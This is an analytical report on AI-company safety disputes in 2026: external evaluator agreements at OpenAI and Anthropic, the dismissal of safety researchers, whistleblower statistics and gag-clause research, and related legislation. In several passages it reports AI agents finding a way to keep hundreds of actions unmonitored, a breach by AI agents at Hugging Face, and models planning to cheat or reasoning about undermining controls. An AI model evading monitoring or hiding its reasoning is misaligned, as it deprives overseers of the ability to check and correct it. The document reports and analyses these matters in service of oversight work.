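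The agreements still went further than what OpenAI had allowed in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had each placed one researcher at the company as a trial. The researchers found weaknesses that included a way for AI agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages, and the two organisations could not independently disclose what it had removed.

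Under the November terms, OpenAI can still ask for redactions, but Apollo and Transluce are allowed to say how the redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The full version of its report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, whose members otherwise depend on briefings from OpenAI's managers. OpenAI will still be able to withhold evidence, but it will have more difficulty concealing that it did.

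Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists and has credible partners, but says it "does not meet Altman's commitment". On the grading scale, the arrangements at both companies are policy changes, and Anthropic's are closer to what it had promised. The OpenAI agreements are presumably enforceable contracts, but they are short, and OpenAI decides on any further access. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details. If that assessment brings much deeper access, the pilots will look like a sensible beginning rather than a retreat.

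### How much Coxon had to do with it

Amodei and Altman made their pledges four days after Coxon resigned, at the height of the publicity. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation published by Hindustan Times, also places the chief executives' support for pacing after his resignation. But the companies had other reasons to act, most of which came before he resigned.

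The most important event was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. METR published its report on it in late August, and Coxon called the report "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". The break-in therefore helped to cause both his resignation and the concern that the chief executives were responding to. Boise State Public Radio links Altman's promise to the Hugging Face revelations and doesn't mention Coxon. By the time Coxon left, both companies had also taken steps to pause some training while they investigated what their models had done, although OpenAI had begun training a more powerful successor to its Astra model on 28 August.

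Embedded evaluation wasn't new either, since OpenAI's trial with METR and Redwood began seven weeks before Coxon resigned. His main demand was that companies slow down, and a company can train a dangerous model quickly even with evaluators watching. Amodei discussed pace in his essay, but he had already signed Pacing the Frontier.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to reassure people. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and investors had just learned from its own staff that the company thought its product might kill everyone. The combined pressure from Coxon and the planned listing may have made the essay more urgent.

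Without Coxon, Anthropic would probably have offered something similar in the following months, and OpenAI would probably have continued to run trials. The two chief executives seem less likely to have committed themselves within a day of each other, in words as specific as "employee-like access". Coxon deserves some credit for the timing and the publicity. The phrase was useful because critics could compare the November agreements with it.

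OpenAI itself credited the White House accord of 29 September, which its president, Greg Brockman, had signed. Its announcement said that the assessments supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reads this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act. That is a little strong, because the accord was voluntary. California also sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. The lawsuit can't explain much, since OpenAI had said in early October that it was finalising the contracts, and Transluce announced its own contract on 13 November.

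### David Robinson's essay

Robinson published his reasons for leaving OpenAI in October, in an Atlantic essay titled *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted by Business Today. He wanted AI companies to adopt much stronger safeguards, like those in nuclear power and aviation. He agreed with others who had recently left that the companies were not careful enough, but thought people needed to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws".

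OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident is an example of trial and error. Months before the breach, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) relays this account from a letter by members of Congress, which attributes it to The New York Times. After the breach, OpenAI built new monitors. It said in late October that when it replayed the incident, the monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

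That result is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI already knew what the monitors should look for. But it suggests that the two employees were right that better monitoring was possible. They had warned the company internally about a specific fault, which is the safest and most accepted way for employees to object, and OpenAI put its release schedule first. The operator of a nuclear plant would have to satisfy a regulator about the monitoring before starting the reactor, and an employee who objected wouldn't have to rely on her managers' willingness to listen.

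Robinson's long experience with OpenAI's launch safety reports gives his judgement weight, but his complaint is harder to act on than theirs because it contains no demand that the company could visibly meet or refuse. If he is right, a company could adopt every rule its critics propose and still release models too early, because the people applying the rules would be in a hurry. Nobody outside OpenAI could easily tell whether its culture had improved. Jan Leike's 2024 complaint about "safety culture" had the same weakness.

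### Two earlier dismissals

Coxon and Robinson chose when to leave. OpenAI dismissed others who had raised concerns there, and has always said that it did so for other reasons.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024. He said in a podcast interview that June that he had shared a memo with board members arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies, and that he had received a formal warning for it. OpenAI later told him it had dismissed him for sharing a document with outside researchers. He described the document as a brainstorming paper on safety with anything sensitive removed. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Mowshowitz finds it credible that the stated reason was a pretext, as Aschenbrenner claims, and notes that OpenAI looked worse for telling him exactly which action had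 led to his dismissal.

The January 2026 dismissal of the safety executive who had objected to a product launch is harder to judge. She denies the discrimination complaint against her, and its details are private, so outsiders have only the timing to go on. The timing is weak evidence because objecting to launches is part of a safety executive's job, and if she objects to one every month or two, any dismissal will come soon after an objection. Showing retaliation would take more evidence, such as a record of how OpenAI had treated similar accusations against people who hadn't objected to anything.

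### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, two days after Brockman signed the White House accord. All three worked on safety, and their dispute with the company involved the chain of thought, a feature of modern AI models.

Since late 2024, companies have sold "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before answering. People, or other AI models, can read these steps and sometimes catch a model planning to cheat. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability to monitor models. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Balesni explained that companies could severely hamper such monitoring by making AIs "much better at thinking inside their heads". That might also make the models more capable,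 so each company has a reason to do it before its rivals.

In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, wrote a proposal for AI companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he then shared a version with Greenblatt that contained no company secrets.

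Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read records of the agents' actions, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

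On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak and called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

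The researchers gave their side in interviews and in the letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, which they posted on Thursday 8 October. A research leader had already replied in a staff memo the day before. OpenAI issued a public statement on Friday 9 October, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) printed in full.

| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
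| Why OpenAI dismissed them | Balesni believes it was for putting safety before the company's near-term interests | They broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information"; the breach of trust went beyond what they described |
| The leak to The Information | They were not the source, don't know who was, and thought the article harmed their work | It suspected Greenblatt, according to Balesni; it did not mention the leak in its public statement |
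| Contact with outside safety groups | It was part of their jobs, and they believe they stayed within them | They handled information outside established procedures |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice", says Korbak | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the sole reason |
| An executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting, asked OpenAI to remove it, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |
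| Safety concerns | They had criticised the company openly, and raised concerns about less monitorable designs | It encourages such criticism and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns |

Neither side has documented its account. The three say that OpenAI never told them in writing what sensitive information they had mishandled, and the company has not said publicly what it was or which policy they broke. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak said the company's reason was that he had used "unsanctioned channels". The researchers also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

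The researchers have published no written authorisation for Balesni to speak with Greenblatt or for Korbak to use Signal. The disappearing messages might have shown whether the researchers passed on secrets, but the messages are presumably gone. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. He is probably the only other person who knows what most of the messages said, and he too has a personal interest in the matter.

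All three were outspoken. Shortly before the dismissals, Balesni had written publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. This does not by itself show retaliation, because an honest leak investigation would probably have reached the same people. It would have started with whoever was in touch with Greenblatt, and they would mostly have been safety researchers with strong views about monitoring. OpenAI questioned other employees as well, and the Journal reports only three dismissals. No public evidence settles whether any of the others had also used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs. If some had, the case for retaliation would be much stronger, while OpenAI's account would look better if nobody else had used Signal this way.

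OpenAI also had a real secret to protect. The design of a new model may be worth billions of dollars, and Anthropic refuses to share its designs even with the outside evaluators it invites. Few people would call it an attack on free speech if a company dismissed an engineer for passing such designs to a competitor.

OpenAI's denial is narrower than it seems. The company may well be sincere that it didn't dismiss anyone for having a safety concern. But by all accounts, including its own, the offence involved how the researchers dealt with outside safety organisations, when working with those organisations was part of their job. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". If so, an employee could have broken a rule without knowing it existed, which would usually lead to a warning. Only the "breach of trust" could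 justify going straight to dismissal, so the dispute depends on a breach that OpenAI hasn't described.

OpenAI may have good reasons for being vague. Employers usually keep personnel matters private, and a detailed accusation could lead to a defamation suit. But a weak explanation would also hurt OpenAI more than vagueness does, as the company had found with Aschenbrenner. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. They are advocates, and their criticism assumes that OpenAI had agreed to share that kind of information.

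### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups.

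The members also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place, a bigger demand than any in the researchers' letter. They noted that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar, on 31 August, had not mentioned the two employees who had warned executives about monitoring before the breach.

As members of the minority party, the 20 could ask questions but not compel answers. In January, Democrats will take control of the House and its committees, which can issue subpoenas. A committee could then demand the records of the leak investigation, which would probably do more to settle the dispute than public statements. The dismissals have therefore created a new legal risk for OpenAI, whether or not the accusations are true.

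### Whether remaining staff speak less

Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid to raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but he is also a party to the dispute. Mowshowitz observed soon after the dismissals that people still at OpenAI had not commented publicly, although the company had previously been unusually tolerant of staff who argued with it online.

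Neither piece of evidence is strong. Staff may stay quiet about a colleague's dismissal because they don't know the facts, because lawyers have told them to, or because they think OpenAI was right. A count of the concerns employees raised through internal channels before and after October would be better evidence, but OpenAI publishes no such figures. A fall in the number of staff who sign the next public letter would also be informative.

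There is still good reason to expect employees to be afraid. Before October, a safety researcher could believe that OpenAI would treat a careless message to an outside expert as a mistake. Afterwards she would have to consider that it might get her dismissed. Because OpenAI didn't publish what the three had done, employees have to avoid anything that might resemble it, including conversations the company would have welcomed. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, publicly told staff that the company could fire them at any moment.

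OpenAI said it would "continue to be extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. A nervous employee would find that hard to rely on, because the three researchers say they were dismissed for good-faith conduct.

The rules for embedded assessors may add to the effect. An employee who hasn't been approved in advance can tell Apollo's team about a problem only after OpenAI knows that she has approached them. She might be safe, but she would be identifying herself to the company as someone with something to tell outsiders, weeks after it dismissed three people over contacts with outsiders. An evaluator under these terms will probably learn a great deal from documents and models but less from worried staff.

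### What the three recommendations obtained

The researchers made three recommendations but didn't ask for their jobs back. In the memo of 7 October, OpenAI's research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, because no company would announce that it opposed open discussion or was abandoning a public commitment.

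The first was that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and not use the dismissals as an excuse to drop them. OpenAI has partly kept that promise, with agreements with four organisations, including METR, whose work the researchers particularly feared for. This is a policy change, but it does not give the auditors employee-like access. The letter probably made it more embarrassing for OpenAI to abandon the programme, but the accord and Altman's own pledge had already committed the company to something similar. Korbak wrote that Altman's promise had turned out to be "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

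The second was that OpenAI and other companies not go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor. OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", and pointed to its research on the subject. This is only an endorsement, so each company can wait for the others to commit first, and none has to give up a more powerful design in the meantime. Koch and his co-authors note that OpenAI released Astra two days after Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race of this kind, and that its own documents describe Astra as harder to monitor. In one improvement, which the letter may not have caused, Apollo will examine whether a model's reasoning about undermining its controls would be detectable, so people outside OpenAI should learn something about how well monitoring still works.

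The researchers' third request was that OpenAI publicly reaffirm its open culture and explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company did the first part the day after the letter was published, writing that "spirited and highly critical" debates happened there every day. That again counts as an endorsement. The second part would have taken almost no effort, and Mowshowitz called it "a key early test". OpenAI has since written rules about whom the embedded assessors may talk to, but it has announced no general rules for its own staff. A researcher who wants to discuss a problem with an outside expert still has to guess which conversations could get her fired.

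## What surveys and statistics show about whistleblowers and gag clauses

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much its staff now hold back, or how likely they would be to face retaliation if they spoke. Research on other employers gives some idea of both, since it covers how often known whistleblowers faced retaliation and what workers publish once a law weakens the contracts that silence them. There is much less research on the staff of AI companies.

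### Thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines past whistleblowing cases to help governments design an office that receives tips about AI companies. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The researchers typically spent between an hour and a half and three hours on each case, mostly reading interviews and news reports, and recorded up to 58 facts. Where a fact was unclear, they gave a range. At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the rate is 57% to 67%.

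Most of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied were well-educated, middle-aged employees of large organizations. At least 26 acted partly for moral reasons. At least ten also had a grudge, and eight had a financial motive. Because whistleblowers have an interest in looking selfless, Beri and Baker checked their accounts against other people's. They also cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello of 26 people who had reported pharmaceutical companies. Those people stood to receive a share of any money the government recovered, but they still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives.

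Half of the 30 first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually told someone outside it. This fits the idea that people go outside when reporting internally fails. The famous cases probably understate how many people report internally first. According to AIWI's forum post *Call on AI companies* (2025), three-quarters of SEC whistleblower award recipients had first tried to deal with the problem internally.

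The retaliation was often severe. At least eight of the 30 suffered harassment, at least six unjustly lost their jobs and four received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%. Beri and Baker think AI staff may have more to lose, because their pay is very high and many people in the industry know each other. But rival companies compete to hire AI researchers, an advantage that most of the 30 presumably lacked.

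Beri and Baker recorded much less about what happened to the organisations. At least 67% had already faced another whistleblower, and at least 53% faced one later. These figures might mean that whistleblowing seldom reforms an employer, or they might reflect the organisations' size. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees, so a second scandal may have nothing to do with the first. The US National Security Agency appears three times among the 30 cases, which also suggests that the lists favour organisations that the press already watches.

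### Why famous cases can't give a success rate

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only whistleblowers whose reports had some effect. They wanted to include reports that achieved nothing and wrongdoing that nobody reported, but such cases rarely become public.

Relying on famous cases can greatly overstate how often whistleblowers succeed. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and 100 of them get it stopped. If 30% of the successes become famous but only 1% of the failures do, a list of famous cases will contain 30 successes and 9 failures. A researcher who worked from the list would conclude that 77% of whistleblowers succeed, when the true figure is 10%.

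The same caution applies to AIWI's review of six named whistleblowers in AI and technology, all of whom brought about some change at their companies. Whistleblowers whose companies ignored them would be less likely to become well known. One of the six, Shane Jones, warned that Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft updated some safety features but never withdrew the product. AIWI counts this as a company-level change, and on the grading scale it is a policy change, but by Near and Miceli's stricter standard the report was effective only if the pictures stopped.

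Regulators' records come closer to a full count. In its 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, or about one for every 530 tips. This ratio isn't a success rate either, because many tips are worthless, awards often come years after the tip, and the SEC pays only when a case ends in a large penalty. But it suggests that the public hears about only a small share of reports.

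Famous cases also mislead about anonymity. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought it, and two of those were later exposed. By contrast, about 52% of reports to American company hotlines were anonymous, according to a 2025 survey by NAVEX, a compliance software company, of more than 2 million reports at over 4,000 organisations. Mondaq's *Increased Anonymous Reporting Is A Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, which reports these figures, adds that employers find anonymous reports harder to investigate and often confirm fewer of them. Near and Miceli predicted this. Anonymous reports might also be weaker to begin with, because people with poor evidence have more reason to hide.

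### What workers wrote after the law changed

*Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) avoids this problem because it covers millions of ordinary workers and doesn't depend on anyone becoming famous. It examines laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that took effect between January 2019 and January 2020 and stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct, such as harassment. The paper counts both confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses as non-disclosure agreements, because employers often put them in the same contract. About 57% of American workers had signed such an agreement.

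The researchers measured what workers were willing to publish by reading reviews on Glassdoor, where staff anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars and list the pros and cons of the job. They couldn't tell which reviewers had signed an agreement, but they knew the share of workers who had in each industry, from 41% in construction to 70% in professional and technical services. If the agreements had been silencing people, ratings should have fallen most in the industries that used them most, and only in the three states.

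As an invented example, suppose that after California's law, ratings fell by 0.3 stars in professional services and by 0.1 in construction, a gap of 0.2. Suppose also that in states without a new law, ratings in professional services fell by 0.1 stars relative to construction. That 0.1 can't be due to the law, so subtracting it from the 0.2 leaves 0.1 stars as the law's effect on the difference between the two industries.

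The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that after the laws, the average rating fell by about 6%. The part of each review that listed drawbacks became about 8% longer, while the part that listed advantages stayed the same length. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, but an earlier draft of the study, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), found that only about 1.9% of reviews mentioned harassment, so a 24% increase would bring the share to about 2.4%.

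Workers also became more willing to give their job titles. In the draft, the share of negative reviewers who hid their title fell from about 16% to about 12%. Glassdoor had made titles harder to hide by changing its review form shortly before California's law took effect. But it changed the form in other states too, so the comparison with those states should remove most of that effect.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

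The 6% figure relies partly on extrapolation. Sockin and colleagues assumed that the effect is proportional to the share of workers who have signed, so it would be zero in an industry where nobody had. No industry had a share below 41% or much above 70%. By the draft's estimates, the law lowered ratings by only about 0.08 stars more in the industry with the most agreements than in the one with the fewest. A simpler comparison of industries that used the agreements heavily in the three states with the same industries elsewhere showed a fall of 0.044 stars, or about 1%.

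The researchers have good reason to distrust the simpler comparison, because the same states had passed other laws against workplace harassment, which probably improved working conditions and so raised ratings. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but its size is less so.

It is also unclear which part of the laws caused the effects. All three laws weakened workers' contracts and protected workers from retaliation, and either change could have led them to review their employers more frankly. The effects shrank by 20% to 30% when the researchers controlled for local newspaper coverage of such agreements, so some workers may have spoken up because they had only just learned that they could.

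Ratings also fell for matters that the laws didn't mention, such as career opportunities and senior management. One explanation is that vague contracts had kept people quiet about far more than unlawful conduct, and the laws made them less anxious about speaking up in general. Another is that workers in those states were becoming unhappier with their employers for some other reason, but that reason would have had to affect them most in the industries with the most agreements. The first explanation seems likelier, especially as the same person tended to give lower ratings after the change than before it.

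Other researchers have used similar state laws to study effects beyond Glassdoor. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, Cheng, Li and Yang found that whistleblowers prompted more federal safety inspections after states restricted the agreements. In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found more news about the affected companies, especially about legal issues and social responsibility. The articles were more negative and moved share prices more. The increase in news was concentrated among companies with many employees and a high media profile, which is true of Google.

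Near and Miceli would ask whether the employers then behaved better. The closest evidence is an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, which found that after such laws, workplaces became safer, other working conditions improved and companies filled vacancies faster. This is consistent with the falling ratings, because staff could first describe bad conditions and employers could then improve them to attract recruits. But these studies all depend on a few states that changed their laws at about the same time, shortly before or during the pandemic. If something else set those states apart, it could bias all the studies' results.

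### Clauses that nobody enforces

OpenAI said it had never used its threat to cancel equity, and Google promised not to enforce its lifetime clause against people who had left. The Glassdoor results suggest that such clauses can silence people even when companies don't enforce them. More than 100 employers have gone to court to make Glassdoor identify reviewers, and most of them failed. Glassdoor has millions of reviews, so hardly any reviewer can have faced a lawsuit, yet reviewers became franker when the legal risk fell. Glassdoor reviews are anonymous, so the effect is probably larger on people who speak under their own names.

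The 2022 draft gives the example of Pariss Athena, who talked on a podcast about racism at a large technology company where she had been an intern. Almost as soon as it came out, she remembered that she was under a non-disclosure agreement and asked the host to remove the episode, without the company having to do anything.

This raises the cost of dropping a clause from an exit contract. In the invented example, a company would spend $2 million on legal work to drop a clause it doesn't use. If the clause also discourages criticism that would drive away recruits or customers, dropping it costs more than that, and the company has a selfish reason to keep a clause it never intends to enforce. The effect of news coverage also suggests that freeing people quietly does less good than telling everyone they are free. OpenAI released most of its former staff from the ban on criticism, but at least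 one of them thought he still couldn't say so.

This evidence applies less well to people who want to warn of dangers that break no law, because the state laws protected workers who described unlawful conduct, and Sockin and colleagues studied what people say about their jobs. A researcher who criticises her company's safety testing may have to use confidential information, which none of these laws lets her publish.

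### What is known about AI staff

AIWI has been running an anonymous survey of staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The questions cover what concerns staff might raise, what stops them, which channels they could use and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI designed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. AIWI has promised a report, but no results are public yet.

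The design of AIWI's survey shows how hard it is to survey people who fear being identified. Respondents can skip any question, including where they work. To keep out impostors, AIWI adds questions that only an insider could easily answer and checks for inconsistent responses. It assures respondents that it collects no metadata, but also says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to detect false entries. The two statements presumably refer to different kinds of data, but a cautious safety researcher might well quit the survey after reading them. The people who do respond will probably include many with a grievance and perhaps few of the most frightened.

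For now the main evidence is a set of interviews that AIWI described in 2025. AIWI reported that many current and former insiders didn't know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One said of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". *Call on AI companies* doesn't give the number of interviews, and AIWI was using them to campaign for companies to publish their policies. The interviews took place before OpenAI and Anthropic published their current rules and before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. Since then, staff may have learned more about the channels and come to trust them less.

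Research on the wider AI workforce has similar findings. In an interview study described in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, engineers said that raising concerns harmed them professionally. The lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, concluded that more training wouldn't help much because the engineers already knew and cared about ethical problems. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which workers kept quiet because they feared for their reputations. Neither study measures silence at OpenAI or Anthropic, because people who build ordinary software with AI have different worries from those who train frontier models.

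Even a well-run survey could make a company look healthier than it is. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026), whose authors include Thilo Tamme and Andrej Levin, describes a consulting firm where staff rated aspects of their work and then discussed the same subjects with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, someone gave a good rating and then voiced a substantial concern. Staff also softened what they said and avoided assigning blame. If staff at AI companies behave similarly, a survey in which most say they are satisfied would be little evidence about safety, but widespread admissions of fear would be hard to dismiss.

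### Whether insiders persuade the public

Much of the case for speaking out depends on people being more likely to believe a warning from an insider. That is plausible, and researchers could easily test it by showing thousands of people the same warning about AI, attributing it to a current employee, someone who had resigned or a university professor, and asking how worried they were. No such experiment on AI warnings seems to have been published.

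Public concern about AI was high in September 2026, but Jacob Coxon's resignation, the essay by Anthropic's chief executive and the break-in at Hugging Face all became public within about two months of each other. An ordinary poll taken afterwards can't separate their effects on that concern.

Investors and job seekers provide some indirect evidence. The stronger share-price reactions that Holstead and colleagues found suggest that investors take news seriously when employees are freer to contribute to it. In earlier work, Sockin and Sojourner found that job seekers consider a review less useful if the writer hides details such as her job title. If voters are similar, a researcher who gives her name and position will persuade more people than an anonymous colleague. But investors and job seekers use the information to make their own decisions, while someone reading about AI risk may have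 no decision to make.

### How the theory holds up

The table sets the main predictions about exit and voice beside the research.

| Prediction | Research outside AI | At frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| A gag clause keeps people quiet even if the employer never uses it | Supported: workers wrote more critical reviews after three states restricted such clauses | Not measured; former staff have described the effect |
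| Anonymous reports are easier to dismiss | Partly supported: employers confirm fewer of them, perhaps because some are weaker | No company publishes outcomes |
| Employers improve when staff can criticise them | Some support, from one early draft | Individual cases only |
| Employers give up what is cheap and refuse what is expensive | Not tested | Individual cases only |
| The most demanding people leave first, and the organisation loses its critics | Not tested | Individual cases, mainly at OpenAI |
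| A public resignation encourages colleagues to speak | Not tested | Individual cases only |

The best-supported prediction is about contracts, where AI staff have also had their clearest successes. None of the statistics compare large demands with small ones, or resignations with complaints from people who stay, which are the comparisons that matter most to a safety researcher deciding what to do.

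Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Anyone with access to Glassdoor could compare OpenAI reviews from before and after May 2024 with reviews of companies that kept their gag clauses. The comparison would be rough, because OpenAI had only a few hundred former employees at the time and the scandal may have lowered the ratings they gave. The companies could provide much better evidence, since they know how many concerns their staff raised each month and what happened to those concerns.

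## What insiders changed in law

AI companies can withdraw most of the concessions they have made to staff, so employees who distrust their managers have reason to appeal to public officials. Since the summer of 2024, these employees have contributed to one important statute, California's SB 53, and to a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

On 1 July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. They relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A letter to Sam Altman from Senator Warren's office (2024) quotes the four faults they found in OpenAI's agreements:

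- The ban on disparagement made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves broke securities rules.
- Staff gave up the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

The SEC could have acted on this complaint without deciding whether OpenAI's models were dangerous, because the rule is about contracts. It had already enforced the rule against a privately held company in 2023, when it fined Monolith Resources, an energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff waive whistleblower rewards. But the rule protects only reports of securities violations, so a researcher who thought a model unsafe would have to argue that the company had misled its investors about the model's safety.

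The whistleblowers asked the SEC to take enforcement action even if OpenAI had already reformed, so that other AI companies would take notice. The SEC is not known to have acted. OpenAI told senators that it had sent staff a further message and updated its documents in July, the month the complaint became public. These steps may have been a response to the complaint, but by the end of July the company was also answering questions from Congress.

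### Questions from Congress

Five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican with a long interest in whistleblowers, wrote on 1 August about OpenAI's contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, followed on 8 August.

Jason Kwon answered the first letter for OpenAI on 31 July. He cited the company's anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, and an employee handbook that allowed staff to report to any government agency. According to Warren and Trahan's summary, he also wrote that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms of all current and former employees. In May, however, the company had made an exception for mutual agreements. Either OpenAI had dropped that exception by July, or Kwon's answer or the summary of it was too broad.

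The five senators had also asked about the 20% of computing power that OpenAI promised in 2023. Altman replied publicly on 1 August that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This was harder to check than the original promise, because if "safety efforts" include routine testing of products before release, OpenAI could reach 20% without any research on systems smarter than people.

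Warren and Trahan asked how many reports OpenAI's hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them and whether the company had penalised anyone who used it. They also asked which document would prevail if the handbook allowed a report and an employment agreement forbade it. This matters because a company can quickly rewrite its handbook without changing the agreements that former employees have already signed.

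They set a deadline of 22 August, but OpenAI has never published the figures. The two also wrongly attributed to the Right to Warn letter a statement that its signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Those words do not appear in the letter, but they resemble Daniel Kokotajlo's explanation of why he left.

### Saunders before the Senate

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on insiders' views of AI. William Saunders, formerly of the Superalignment team, testified alongside Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, and two other witnesses.

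Saunders said that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years and that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He expected OpenAI to say it was improving, but he and others who had resigned doubted that it would be ready in time. He asked Congress to protect whistleblowers, require outside testing of models before and after release, and set up an independent oversight body. Congress had enacted none of these measures by December 2026.

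Even so, Saunders testified to legislators about a specific weakness, the poor security around GPT-4, whereas the open letter's signatories had described dangers in general terms.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature had meanwhile passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to test whether it could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and to be able to shut it down. It would also have protected staff who reported an unreasonable risk of such harm to the state, even if the company was obeying the law.

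OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when a bill was actually under consideration. On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. They said it was feasible and appropriate for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

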